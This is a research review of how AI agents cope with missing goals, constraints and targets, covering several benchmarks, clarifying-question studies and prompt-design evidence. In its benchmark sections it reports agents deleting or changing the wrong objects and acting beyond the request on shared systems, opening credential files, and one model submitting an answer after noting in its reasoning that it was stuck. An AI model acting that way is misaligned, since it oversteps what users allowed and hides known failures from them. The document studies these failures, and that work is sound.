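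Omission is only part of the reason compliance falls. In one task, an agent finds times for a meeting and drafts the invitation. The complete description forbids opening certain profiles and validation files, and the tools that open them carry warnings about private data and credentials. The version with the missing constraint drops both the ban and the warnings, and it invites the agent to use any such material "that appears useful". An agent that opens the files is therefore following the new text, without being told that they contain credentials. Deleting only the ban might have lowered compliance much less.

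The low completion rates also need careful interpretation. When the task of counting a file's lines is given without its goal, the description contains no request, so even the best guess would almost never succeed. The sensible response is to stop and ask. Agents asked in 31.8% of the runs with missing goals, but nobody answered. Some completion checks also depend on the steps an agent takes. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol produced a report that passed every check on its contents, but the run counted as incomplete because the agent hadn't listed the available tools first and had opened a preview dashboard.

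Gaps in context increased token use the most, by an average of 67,000 tokens per run compared with the complete description, probably because agents searched and compared possible sources. With ambiguous context, the average number of turns rose from 7.2 to 10.0, and the share of runs that hit the time limit rose from 3.9% to 9.5%.

When the goal was missing, the median run used 58,000 tokens, fewer than the 74,000 with the complete text, but the tenth of runs that used the most tokens used at least 289,000, compared with 195,000. Many agents stopped early, and a few kept searching for a long time. Nearly all of the runs that used few tokens left the task unfinished, so the lower median doesn't show that the agents worked more efficiently.

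Agents also succeeded less consistently when context was missing. With complete descriptions, they solved 85.0% of tasks at least once in three runs and 67.0% in all three. With missing context, they solved 34.3% at least once and 7.2% in all three.

Models that did well with complete descriptions did much worse with weakened ones. GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded in about 82% of runs with the complete text, but in an average of 13.6% across the six weakened versions. GLM-5.3's success rate fell from about 69% to 23.7%. The harness also affected results. On the weakened versions, Luna succeeded in 22.7% of runs in Codex, OpenAI's coding harness, and in 4.9% in another harness, NanoBot.

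Huang and colleagues estimated how much success rates would have risen if the agents' questions had been answered. They assigned each run in which an agent asked a question the success rate of the same system with complete instructions. Estimated success rose by 24.1 points when goals were missing but by 3.2 points when constraints were missing, because agents asked questions in only 4.9% of the runs with missing constraints. The estimate assumes that an answer restores all the missing information and that the agent hadn't broken a rule before asking.

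### Acting on the wrong target

Ji and colleagues built UnderSpecBench to measure damage like that in the PocketOS case. It has 69 families of system-administration tasks, such as deleting old branches of a code repository, rolling back a release or silencing an alert. Each family has 32 wordings, for a total of 2,208 prompts. The wordings vary in how clearly they state the action (four levels), how exactly they identify the target (four levels), and whether the action affects a contained system or a shared one that other people depend on (two levels). The environment and the correct action stay the same within each family.

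The agents worked without anyone approving their commands. After each run, a program compared the system's state before and after and checked for two faults, changing the wrong object and going beyond the request. A safe success is a run that performed the right action and had neither fault. The figures are percentages of all runs, except in the last column:

| Harness and model | Safe success | Wrong target | Beyond the request | Either fault | Either fault, among runs that acted |
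|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8 | 15.8 | 26.0 | 27.9 | 58 |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3 | 20.3 | 31.0 | 32.2 | 56 |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek V4 | 36.8 | 31.8 | 44.4 | 46.3 | 56 |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4 | 13.1 | 24.9 | 27.0 | 56 |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5 | 24.3 | 31.4 | 32.6 | 68 |

The range in the last column, 55.8% to 67.8%, covers only runs in which the agent acted, although the paper's abstract presents it as a share of all runs. DeepSeek V4 had the most safe successes and the most faults because it acted in 83% of runs, while the two set-ups with Haiku acted in about 48%. When they did act, all three were at fault about equally often.

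Vague descriptions of the target caused the most harm. Among runs in which the agent acted, safe success fell from 67.9% when the instructions identified one exact target to 8.6% when a phrase such as "the old one" could refer to several. The share of runs that changed a wrong object rose from 9.6% to 75.1%. Vague descriptions of the action caused less harm, lowering safe success from 50.9% to 29.4%.

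If an instruction to delete a branch fits four branches equally well, an agent can pick the right one at most a quarter of the time. This limits its success but doesn't excuse deleting the wrong branch, because the agent can always leave all four alone. A model that must write a program for a coding exercise doesn't have that option, so a wrong guess may be unavoidable.

The possible damage hardly affected what the agents did, as they acted about as often on shared systems (64.0% of runs) as on contained ones (65.5%). They went beyond the request far more often in tasks on live systems (59.8% of runs for deployment and traffic, 77.2% for infrastructure and monitoring) than in other kinds of tasks (14.4% to 37.6%). A setting in a shared system often affects more than the object the user named, so even a reasonable command can change things the user didn't ask to change.

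Many agents that didn't act asked a question instead. Haiku asked in 38.3% of runs in OpenCode and 44.5% in Claude Code, while DeepSeek V4 asked in 1.7%. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in Codex but only 10.5% in OpenCode, where it more often stopped after an analysis or a trial run. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of agents that write research reports, has a separate category for agents that state an assumption and carry on. A reader can see and correct an assumption stated in a report, but an assumption stated after a deletion comes too late to prevent it.

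These rates come from a deliberately severe test. Ji and colleagues generated most of the wordings mechanically, simulated some of the services, and removed the approval step that many companies require. Two of the three models are small, and stronger models may be more careful.

### Where the three benchmarks agree

Missing details lowered success in all three benchmarks, even though the agents could explore. Exploring seems to have helped more when the environment contained only one plausible answer. In a code repository, a bug report often leads to one place, and agents coped well when the file name was left out. Agents had more ways to go wrong in UnderSpecBench, where several objects fit the same vague phrase, and in AM-Bench, which adds tools that lead to the wrong sources.

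The benchmarks also show that task completion is a poor measure of whether the agent did what the user wanted. In AM-Bench, leaving out the constraint did not change task completion. In UnderSpecBench, the system with the most safe successes also changed more wrong objects than any other system. LHAW's checkpoints measure progress towards the result, so they would miss much of this harm.

None of the three studies shows how often agents fail on ordinary incomplete requests. Pu and colleagues removed the details they expected to matter most, and the other two teams built environments in which it was easy to guess wrong. The comparisons between kinds of missing information are therefore more informative than the overall failure rates.

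Agents asked about some gaps far more than others. In AM-Bench, they asked about a missing goal over six times as often as about a missing constraint. In UnderSpecBench, they asked more as the target became vaguer, but hardly more when a mistake would affect a shared system. An agent can't choose its next step without a goal or a clear target, but it can finish a task with a constraint missing and see no sign that it should have asked.

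## Whether models notice that something is missing and ask

A missing detail does little harm if the model asks about it and the user knows the answer. For this to work, the model has to notice the gap, judge whether it matters, ask a question that brings out the detail, and use the answer. Researchers need to test these abilities separately, because a failure in any of them can produce the same wrong result.

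### When a question is worth asking

Questions take up the user's time, so a model shouldn't ask about everything. Let p be the chance that the result is right if the model guesses, and a the chance that it is right if the model asks first. Let L be the cost of a wrong result and c the cost of the interruption. Asking pays if

$$(a-p)\,L > c$$

Suppose a user wants a sorted list, the model's guess about the direction is right 80% of the time, and a question takes up 2 minutes of the user's time. If the user can fix a wrong order in 5 minutes, a clear answer saves only 0.2 × 5 = 1 minute on average, so the model should guess. If the list goes to a customer and a mistake loses the user an hour, the answer saves 12 minutes and the model should ask. Asking is still worthwhile if there is only a 50% chance that the user knows the answer. The model then has to guess half the time, so it is right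 90% of the time overall and the expected saving is 6 minutes.

A model that misses the gap treats the chance that its guess is right (p) as 1 and never asks. One that notices the gap but misjudges its importance uses the wrong value for the time lost to a wrong guess (L). If the question is badly aimed or the model ignores the answer, the chance of being right after asking (a) is no higher than p, and the question wastes 2 minutes of the user's time. Overconfidence also keeps a model from asking. If it rates its guess as 99% likely to be right, the expected saving from asking in the one-hour case is only 0.6 minutes, less than the 2 minutes the question takes.

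### Vague bug reports

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used the 500 repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified to test whether models notice missing details, what they ask, and how they use the answers. GPT-4o condensed each bug report into a vague summary, often dropping code and error messages that real vague reports tend to keep. Agents based on six models then tried to fix the bugs. In one condition, they had to question a simulated user, also played by GPT-4o, who had the full report and knew which files needed changes.

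All six models solved significantly more tasks when they asked questions. Claude Sonnet 4 then reached 89% of the success rate it had with full reports, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 about 80%, DeepSeek-V2 59% and Llama 3.1 70B 54%. These percentages differ from the share of the loss that questions recovered. If a vague report lowers success from 50% to 30% and questions raise it to 40%, the agent reaches 80% of its full-report success rate but recovers only half of what it lost.

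Questions were compulsory in that condition because the agents almost never asked otherwise. To test detection, Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave each agent either the full or the vague report at random and made questions optional. A mild prompt told the agent that it could ask if anything was unclear, and a strong one told it that asking was critical to success. The table shows how often agents asked about a full report (a false alarm) and how often they failed to ask about a vague one (a miss):

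| Model | False alarms, mild | Misses, mild | False alarms, strong | Misses, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8% | 44% | 3% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0% | 81% | 36% | 10% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 0% | 97% | 6% | 66% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 30% | 31% | 4% | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46% | 57% | 93% | 6% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The strong prompt reduced both kinds of error only for Sonnet 4. Llama asked about nearly every report, full or vague, so its low miss rate is not evidence that it could tell them apart. The prompt mostly changed how often agents asked rather than how well they chose when to ask. Similarly, the agents in LHAW asked more or less often depending on how busy they were told the user was.

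Even Sonnet 4's result may overstate its ability to notice missing details. The vague reports were summaries written in a visibly different style, so an agent could recognise one without knowing what was missing. However, the researchers counted only questions asked in the first three turns, which could understate this ability, since an agent might reasonably look at the code before asking.

Asking more questions didn't bring in much more information. Qwen 3 Coder asked roughly six questions per task and Sonnet 4 roughly four, but they scored nearly the same (0.179 and 0.171) on a measure of how much the answers added to the description. The Sonnet models explored the code first and asked only about what they couldn't find there. DeepSeek-V2 often asked about implementation details that the user didn't know.

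Qwen also sometimes asked where the relevant files were, received their location and then searched the code for them anyway. It solved 52.4% of the tasks on which it obtained file locations and 55.4% of the others. It may have asked about locations on harder tasks, so the lower rate doesn't prove that the locations were useless to it.

### When repeated attempts agree on the wrong answer

Some systems test whether a description is unclear instead of relying on the model to report it. ClarifyGPT, for example, has a model write several programs from the same description and runs them on the same inputs. If the outputs differ, the model asks the user about the difference. Otherwise, the system returns one of the programs.

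In July 2026, Richter and Papadakis showed that this check often fails to detect missing details, because a model can settle on a single wrong reading. GPT-4.1-mini's ten programs agreed on 56.1% of the incomplete MBPP problems, including 32.3% of all the incomplete problems where they agreed on a wrong reading. Agreement still carried some information, since a single program was right 42% of the time when the ten agreed and only about 20% of the time when they disagreed.

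How reliably agreement indicates a correct answer depends on the problems. About 14% of the unanimous answers were wrong on the edited HumanEval problems, compared with about 60% on LiveCodeBench. But the models agreed on wrong LiveCodeBench answers about as often with the original descriptions, so the difficulty of those problems seems to matter more than the missing details.

Richter and Papadakis also simulated the whole procedure by giving a model the intended program and having it answer questions as the user. GPT-4.1-mini's success rate on the incomplete MBPP problems rose from 32.7% to 51.3%, compared with 75.8% with the original text. The system never asked a question when the first programs agreed on a wrong answer. Questions also failed to help when every program shared a basic mistake and differed only on an edge case, since the model then asked about the edge case. By the end,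 the share of problems with a unanimous wrong answer had risen to 48.7%. This included every remaining failure, because the conversation stops only when the programs agree.

Sampling more programs helps only if the model sometimes writes one based on another reading of the task. If it does so with probability ε, the chance that k programs all miss that reading is (1 − ε)ᵏ. With ε = 0.1 and ten programs, this is 35%. A researcher needs about 300 programs per problem to be 95% confident of seeing any given reading that the model produces at least 1% of the time. Richter and Papadakis estimate that this would cost over $391 for the 378 MBPP problems with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with $13 for ten programs per problem.

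Disagreement among the programs is therefore a useful warning, but agreement is only weak evidence that a description is complete. A system that estimates p from agreement will set p to 1 when all the programs match, and so will assign no value to asking a question. Methods that pick the most common program also fail when none of the candidates is correct.

### Gaps that appear during the work

A bug report can have gaps that become apparent only when the agent reads the code. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, built 300 tasks with such gaps, half in software repair and half in writing database queries. Each task has three to five gaps, where information may be missing, ambiguous or contradictory. For instance, one query must count "quick pit stops", but nothing defines how short a stop must be to count as quick. The agent can question a simulated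 human, who supplies a detail only if the question targets one of the gaps and otherwise replies "irrelevant question".

Most of the gaps in the task descriptions could not be noticed at the start. In the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked questions about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description.

Trinh and colleagues score questions by precision, the share that target a gap, and recall, the share of gaps that the agent resolves. They combine the two as

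$$\text{Ask-F1}=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

An agent that asks 50 questions to resolve four of five gaps has a recall of 80% and a precision of 8%, which gives an Ask-F1 of 14.5%. Ask-F1 weights all gaps and all questions equally, whereas the rule for when to ask depends on how serious a mistake would be.

With every detail supplied, four models from early 2026 solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks and 67% to 85% of the software tasks at least once in three runs. When they had to ask for the details, they solved 5% to 39% of the database tasks and 1% to 9% of the software tasks. The drop is steep partly because an agent must resolve every gap to solve a task. A typical database task has four gaps. An agent with a 61% chance of resolving each gap would resolve all four in 14% of runs. It would do so at least once in three runs 36%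 of the time, which is close to the 39.3% that Opus 4.6 scored.

When GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex failed, they usually acted on a wrong belief without noticing the gap. Opus 4.6 often noticed the gap, but in 45% of one class of failures it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway. That percentage is approximate because a language model sorted the failures. Still, the example shows that detecting a gap and acting on it are separate abilities.

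Newer models do much better. Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* ranking had these scores in early December 2026:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 79.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 77.3 |
| Grok 4.7 | 76.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.3 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 62.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.7 |

The scores in the ranking are probably pass@3, though the metric is unlabeled. GPT-5.4's score of 9.7 is close to its average pass@3 in the paper (9.3) and far below its Ask-F1 (about 34). Opus 4.6's score is well above the 24 that Scale Labs first published, so something other than the model may have changed. Even so, the best score is now about twice Opus 4.6's in the same ranking. The top three scores have margins of error above four points, so their order is uncertain.

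A higher pass@3 can come from better questions, better use of the answers or better coding. Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that their reference models could almost never pass without asking, but stronger models might guess more of the missing details. Without each new model's Ask-F1 and its score with full information, readers can't tell from the ranking how much of the improvement is in asking.

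Training can improve how well models notice missing details and ask about them. Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B with a reward of 0.3 for each question that asked about a missing detail, a penalty of 0.1 for each that didn't, and a final reward for the share of missing details found. The model asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also helped with software tasks, and vice versa. But every task in the benchmark is missing at least three details, so neither the training nor the scores show whether a model can avoid asking questions when nothing is missing.

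### Finding out what a customer needs

In business projects, many requirements exist only in the customer's head. *Can LLM Agents Be Forward-Deployed Engineers?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recreated one such project, in which an engineer spent four months building a system that turns questions into database queries. Gemini 2.5 Pro played the customer and was given 17 facts from the real project, such as which data the engineer could use for training and how many queries were allowed to fail. The customer's opening message left out 14, 16 or all 17 facts. Agents based on 15 models asked the customer questions and then wrote up the requirements.

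Over 450 conversations, the opening messages withheld 7,050 facts in total. The agents recovered 60.0% of them:

| | Correct in the final document | Missing or wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer disclosed the fact | 3,248 | 874 | 4,122 |
| Customer did not disclose it | 979 | 1,949 | 2,928 |
| Total | 4,227 | 2,823 | 7,050 |

The agents lost 874 (21.2%) of the disclosed facts by leaving them out of the final document or getting them wrong. These make up 31% of all the lost facts. The other 69% never came up in the conversation, so weak questioning caused more losses than poor use of the answers. The agents also got a third of the undisclosed facts right, through inference, guesswork or files that the customer had released.

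Claude Opus 5.5 recovered 81.7% of the facts with an average of 5.5 rounds of questions, while Claude Opus 5 needed 9.0 rounds to recover 81.1%. GPT-5.4 Mini averaged only 1.7 rounds and recovered 40.6%. Asking too little was a common failing of the weaker models, but among the stronger ones, extra rounds did little to increase the share of facts recovered.

A more detailed opening message didn't reliably help models uncover missing facts. Of the 14 facts that every opening left out, the Claude models drew out 53.6% after the most detailed opening and 71.4% after the vaguest. The other models stayed near 30%. A description with a few precise targets may look complete enough to discourage further questions.

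The recovery rate doesn't measure whether an agent correctly judged which facts mattered. In one conversation, Grok 4.7 recovered 82% of the facts but left out the limits on response time, which the finished system had to meet. The rate also doesn't count finding out that the customer hasn't decided something. GPT-5.6 Sol asked when the timing of a response should start and stop, learned that this was undecided, and recorded it as an open question. The system built from its notes later took 16.2 seconds by one way of timing it, against a limit of 15, so the customer's decision could affect whether it passed.

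The exact percentages are uncertain because Gemini 2.5 Flash judged which facts the customer had disclosed and which the agents had recovered. A human reviewer checked 51 facts and agreed with the model about disclosure for 82.4% of them and about recovery for 70.6%. All the conversations also concern a single project.

### Whether late details are worth as much

A model that eventually receives every missing detail may still do worse than one that had all the details from the start. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split 600 complete instructions into small pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per message. The tasks included code, database queries, arithmetic and summaries. Across 15 models and more than 200,000 conversations, splitting the instructions lowered scores by an average of 39%.

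The researchers also gave the models all the pieces in one message, as a list. The models kept 95.1% of their original scores, so rewording explains little of the loss. This control matters because splitting a task can change it. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), which adapts the method to questions that require several steps, reports that the model doing the splitting sometimes revealed an intermediate answer.

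In one of the arithmetic problems, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. A model told about the melting last may already have answered 3 hours, and must then change its answer to 5. Laban and colleagues found that models often answered too early, filled gaps with assumptions and then built on their own wrong answers.

Two further experiments, on four of the six tasks, show that forgetting the details is only part of the problem:

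| How the details arrive | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction in one message | 93.0 | 86.8 |
| All pieces listed in one message | 90.9 | 84.4 |
| One piece per message | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| One piece per message, repeating all earlier pieces | 65.3 | 61.8 |
| One piece per message, then all pieces repeated at the end | 76.6 | 66.5 |

In the last row, the final message again contains everything the model needs. GPT-4o still scored 14 points lower than when it saw the same list in a fresh conversation, and GPT-4o-mini scored 18 points lower. The earlier exchange must therefore have caused some of the drop. In the rule for asking, *a* is lower when the answer comes after the model has attempted a solution, which fits what Gulati and colleagues found for agents.

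The models could still do many of the tasks, but much less reliably. Their scores in the best tenth of runs fell by only 16% on average, while the gap between their best and worst runs more than doubled, to about 50 points. Splitting an instruction into two messages was enough to produce this pattern in the two models tested. In the 2026 version of the paper, Laban and colleagues explain that they scored each conversation by its best answer. A model therefore gets several attempts when the instruction is split but only one when it comes in a single message, so the measured loss is probably too small.

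The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team repeated the test on newer models and still found a loss of 33%, though some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. The Decoder describes the new loss as relative to the single-message list. Measured that way, the 2025 loss would be about 36%, so the improvement may be smaller than the fall from 39% to 33% suggests. The researchers advise users whose conversation has gone wrong to ask the model to summarise all the requirements and then start a new chat with the summary, which removes the earlier attempts.

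The way a user supplies the details also matters. Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints*, ran GPT-5.4 on some of the same tasks. With an ordinary simulated user, it scored 89.9% on arithmetic, compared with 70.7% for the best model in the 2025 experiment, although the sets of problems differ. They then searched for styles of user behaviour that made the model fail while keeping the task solvable. With the style they selected, GPT-5.4's score fell to 56.2% on arithmetic and from 65.2% to 50.4% on database queries. GLM-5.2's arithmetic score fell by only 0.8 points with the style found for it.

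*Found in Conversation* (2026) describes a method for training a model to hold back its answer while details are still arriving, then respond as it would to a single complete message. The researchers conclude from tests on five models that this training can largely close the performance gap between the two cases, although the test sets contain only about 100 instructions per task.

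## Relying on prompts in deployed systems

A company that builds a product on a language model usually writes one prompt and uses it for every customer. Someone who types a request into a chatbot can read the answer and try again, but the company's prompt has to work in thousands of conversations that its developers never read. If the prompt leaves out a requirement, that requirement is missing from all of those conversations.

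The argument against letting a prompt alone carry a system's requirements has four premises:

1. Real prompts leave out requirements that matter.
2. Models meet unstated requirements less often than stated ones.
3. A model often gives no sign that it has missed a requirement.
4. What a model does about an unstated requirement changes when the developer changes the prompt or the model.

If all four are true, a developer can't tell from the prompt how the system will behave, and earlier test results may no longer apply. Developers therefore also need to put important requirements outside the prompt, for example in tests or in the software around the model.

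Most of the evidence comes from Yang and colleagues' experiment with prompts that each stated half of a task's 20 requirements. The three tasks were explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Of the 60 requirements, 21 came from published prompts, and GPT-4o proposed the other 39, partly by brainstorming and by analysing smaller models' mistakes. A script or a judging model checked the outputs, and a person who reviewed 1,095 of the judging model's verdicts agreed with about 96% of them.

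### Developers leave requirements out

Only three of the 21 requirements from published prompts apply in special circumstances rather than to every output, compared with 21 of the other 39 requirements. The published travel prompt, for example, requires a friendly tone and enthusiasm about new cultures but includes nothing about visas or bad weather.

Developers often look for such gaps by reading a few outputs and adding an instruction when something looks wrong. Yang and colleagues calculate how many outputs a developer must read to find a gap with probability s:

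$$N=\frac{\log(1-s)}{\log(1-r\,v\,n)}$$

The number of outputs a developer must read to find a problem depends on how often the requirement applies, how often the model violates it when it applies, and how likely the developer is to notice. Suppose a visa reminder is relevant to 20% of requests and the model leaves it out of half of those responses. A developer who notices every omission must read 29 outputs for a 95% chance of finding the problem. But a missing sentence is easy to overlook, and a developer who notices only half of the omissions must read 59. If a model breaks a safety rule in 1% of outputs, even a developer who notices every violation must read 299 for the same chance.

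The developers of these products may not have wanted the extra requirements. A requirement GPT-4o proposed was kept if even one of three annotators voted for it, and a travel company may not care whether its assistant gives tips for different levels of experience. The comparison shows that prompts omit things some people consider important, but not how often this harms a product. The premise holds if even some omissions are harmful, though, and Yang and colleagues cite a 2024 *WIRED* report on an AI travel adviser that failed to mention the prerequisites for activities it suggested.

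### Models meet unstated requirements less often

In tests of GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B, leaving a requirement out of the prompt lowered the share of outputs that met it by an average of 22.6 percentage points, and by 93.1 points in the worst case. On two further tasks, health advice and lesson planning, outputs met 83.6% of stated requirements and 59.5% of unstated ones.

Models almost always met 41.1% of the unstated requirements, so many omissions were harmless. For 65% of the requirements, at least one combination of model and prompt almost always succeeded. The stronger o3-mini met about a fifth more unstated requirements than Llama. Deleting details from contest problems also did little harm when the samples conveyed the same information.

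Anthropic provides the best recent evidence that stronger models need fewer instructions. According to *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), the company removed over 80% of the system prompt of Claude Code, its coding agent, for models such as Claude Opus 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. For example, it replaced a rule limiting code comments to a single line with an instruction to match the surrounding code, which is a better guide to what a particular project needs.

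But Anthropic only moved some of the removed instructions. It put those for reviewing and verifying code into separate files that the model opens when it needs them, and put others into the descriptions of the model's tools. Coding evaluations also can't detect the loss of a requirement they don't test.

A more capable model can still miss an unstated requirement. Almost every user, for example, needs to understand an agent's final reply without having watched it work. Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested this requirement in *Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents* by having eight recent models carry out research and business projects with a system prompt that didn't mention the reader. Of 480 replies, 54% failed because they referred to things the user had never seen, didn't answer the request or were in the wrong language. One reply cited a paper as "R07", a label from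 the agent's own search.

Claude Opus 5, one of the models for which Anthropic shortened its prompt, had the highest failure rate, 82%, while GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest, 30%. These rates are uncertain because another model judged the replies, and it agreed with the majority of five human readers on 82% of a test set. Replies failed 70% of the time after three or more rounds of tool use, compared with 48% when the agent had used no tools. A model that can do more work on its own may therefore have more opportunities to break this requirement.

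The average effect of leaving out details is a poor guide to the effect of leaving out any one requirement. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, for example, leaving out a user's preferences usually had little effect on research reports, while leaving out limits on the reports' scope lowered scores substantially. Developers therefore have to test the effect of leaving out each requirement they care about.

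### A missed requirement may give no warning

When details were missing, the research reports in that study covered less of what users needed, but their citations were just as accurate, so checking the citations wouldn't reveal the gap. Comparing several answers doesn't reliably reveal it either, because Richter and Papadakis found that a model often interprets the task the same way every time.

The best argument against this premise is that newer models ask more questions. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, GPT-6 Astra fills routine gaps from context and asks when the answer could change the outcome, including in cases where earlier models would have made assumptions. OpenAI offers sample instructions for developers who find that it stops to ask too often. OpenAI's description doesn't include figures for how many important gaps the model misses.

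Whether a model gives a warning also depends on how complete the request looks. In *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization*, Richter, Ghamizi and Papadakis (2026) gave GPT-4.1-mini four sets of incomplete questions. It declined to answer 94.6% of the school maths problems, which contained the final question but none of the facts. It declined only 2.1% of the medical questions and none of the programming tasks, where a plausible answer was still possible. Models are thus least likely to give a warning when the missing details are hardest for a developer to notice.

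Developers can also remove the warnings. One of OpenAI's sample instructions is not to add unsolicited warnings or approval steps over hypothetical risks. This may suit applications where interruptions cause problems, but it makes a missing requirement harder to discover.

### Defaults change with the model and the prompt

Yang and colleagues compared three versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama 3 70B. When a prompt left out a requirement, compliance with it fell by more than 20% after a version change in 5.9% of cases, almost twice as often as when the prompt stated it. Product descriptions from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o were 48% less likely to be easy to skim than those from the May 2024 version.

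Large drops were rare for any single requirement, and most updates left behaviour stable or improved it. But a product has many requirements. If ten are unstated and each has an independent 5.9% chance of a large drop after an update, the chance of at least one is 46%. Stating all ten lowers the chance for each to 3% and the chance of at least one to 26%.

Editing one instruction in a prompt can also change how the model handles something the prompt doesn't mention. After Yang and colleagues excluded requirements that conflict with one another, compliance with a stated requirement had a standard deviation of 0.8 points across prompts, compared with 7 to 8 points for an unstated one.

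These models date from 2024, so the exact rates may not apply to current ones. The AI companies' documentation suggests that defaults still change between models, and the companies have little reason to exaggerate the work of switching to a new one. OpenAI describes GPT-5.5 as more concise by default, so customer-facing products may need explicit instructions about warmth and explanation. Anthropic warns in *Prompting best practices* that Claude Opus 5 writes longer replies than earlier models and that Claude Fable 5.1 gives fewer progress updates.

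### Stating every requirement

Putting every requirement in the prompt can make models follow them less reliably. When Yang and colleagues stated one requirement at a time, models met it in 98.7% of outputs on average. With 19 requirements in the same prompt, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3 70B.

Some requirements conflict with each other. When asked for code explanations that a beginner could follow, models were less likely to cover matters such as error handling and software dependencies. The largest drop for a single requirement was 41.1%. Models also missed requirements that didn't obviously conflict with others. GPT-4o's compliance with an instruction to use analogies and examples fell by 81.3% when it was one of 19 instructions.

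This doesn't mean leaving requirements out is better on average. Compliance can't exceed 100%, so the 22.6-point gap between stated and unstated requirements in the half-complete prompts means the unstated ones averaged at most 77.4%. Both models did better than that on the requirements in the crowded prompt. Leaving a requirement out makes the most sense when the model would meet it anyway, because stating it then gains little and may distract from the others.

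The AI companies now recommend shortening prompts, mainly by cutting instructions about method. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* advises developers to state the desired outcome, the criteria for success and the constraints, and to let the model choose the steps. It also advises them to reserve words such as "always" and "never" for rules without exceptions. Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* warns that the model may follow overly specific instructions when it should change course, and that if instructions are vague, it may adopt common industry practices that don't suit the task.

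### Choosing which requirements to state

Yang and colleagues tested two ways of improving the prompts with 19 requirements. One searches for the best subset to state. Each requirement is either in or out, which gives 2¹⁹, or 524,288, possible prompts. The program tries nine of them, using the earlier results to choose the next, and scores each one by how well the outputs meet all the requirements, including those it left out. The other method rewrites the whole prompt, using the same scores as feedback. The table shows average compliance for Llama 3.3 70B:

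| Prompt | Code explanation | Travel advice | Product descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with 19 requirements | 75.4% | 80.3% | 83.5% |
| OpenAI's general prompt optimiser | 77.4% | 79.8% | 84.5% |
| Rewritten, with a general quality score | 80.4% | 78.5% | 86.8% |
| Rewritten, with a check for each requirement | 84.2% | 81.1% | 91.3% |
| Best subset of requirements | 77.3% | 81.0% | 92.2% |

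The reported 4.8-point gain is the average for the last two methods. Choosing a subset gained 3.8 points by itself and shortened the prompts by more than 40%. Neither method improved travel advice by even one point. Part of the advantage of checking each requirement may come from using more evaluation. When the researchers gave both rewriting methods the same budget on code explanation, the one that used a general score came within 0.2 points of the one that checked each requirement.

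A developer using either method needs a list of requirements and an automatic check for each, so neither method can find a requirement that nobody has thought of. Removing a requirement from the prompt because the model already meets it makes the product depend on default behavior that may change with the next model update. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend continuing to test every requirement on the list, whether or not the prompt states it.

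### Helping people write fuller prompts

A developer's prompt can't supply facts that only the user knows. Richter and colleagues tested whether automatic optimisers could compensate by improving the general instructions that accompany incomplete questions. They also wrote guidelines on what people should include. In programming questions, for example, people should specify whether a function changes its input or returns a new value, and whether a range includes its endpoints.

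They had no real users. A language model played the user and rewrote each question with the correct answer in view, under instructions not to give the answer away. Its guidelines evolved through repeated trials, in which a filter rejected prompts that copied too much of the answer. GPT-4.1-mini then tried to solve the rewritten tasks, with these success rates:

| Task | Full question | Incomplete question | Better of two optimisers | Rewritten without guidelines | Rewritten with guidelines |
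|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice maths | 94.1% | 24.8% | 45.5% | 54.6% | 89.1% |
| School maths | 96.4% | 1.1% | 4.2% | 8.9% | 90.6% |
| Medical questions | 98.6% | 87.7% | 87.9% | 74.9% | 90.4% |
| Programming (MBPP) | 77.0% | 33.9% | 37.8% | 49.7% | 87.6% |

Incomplete questions lowered success by 10.9 to 95.3 points. The largest drop was on school maths problems, which nobody can solve without their numbers, so it doesn't indicate a fault in the model. An optimiser can't supply the numbers either, because they differ from one problem to the next. Optimisation did change how often the model guessed. With one optimiser, GEPA, the model declined to answer 15.8% of the school maths problems, down from 94.6%, while accuracy rose by only 0.1 points. Optimising a prompt for correct answers alone can therefore remove the warning that a requirement is missing.

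The guidelines did much better, but the figures are an upper limit on how much they would help real users, who don't have the correct answer. The comparison also favours the guidelines, because the simulated user was told not to use the answer unless the guidelines explicitly said what to take from it. Part of the gain therefore comes from permission to use the answer. On medical questions, the reported gain of 15.5 points is over a rewrite that had made the questions worse. The gain over the original incomplete questions is only 2.7 points.

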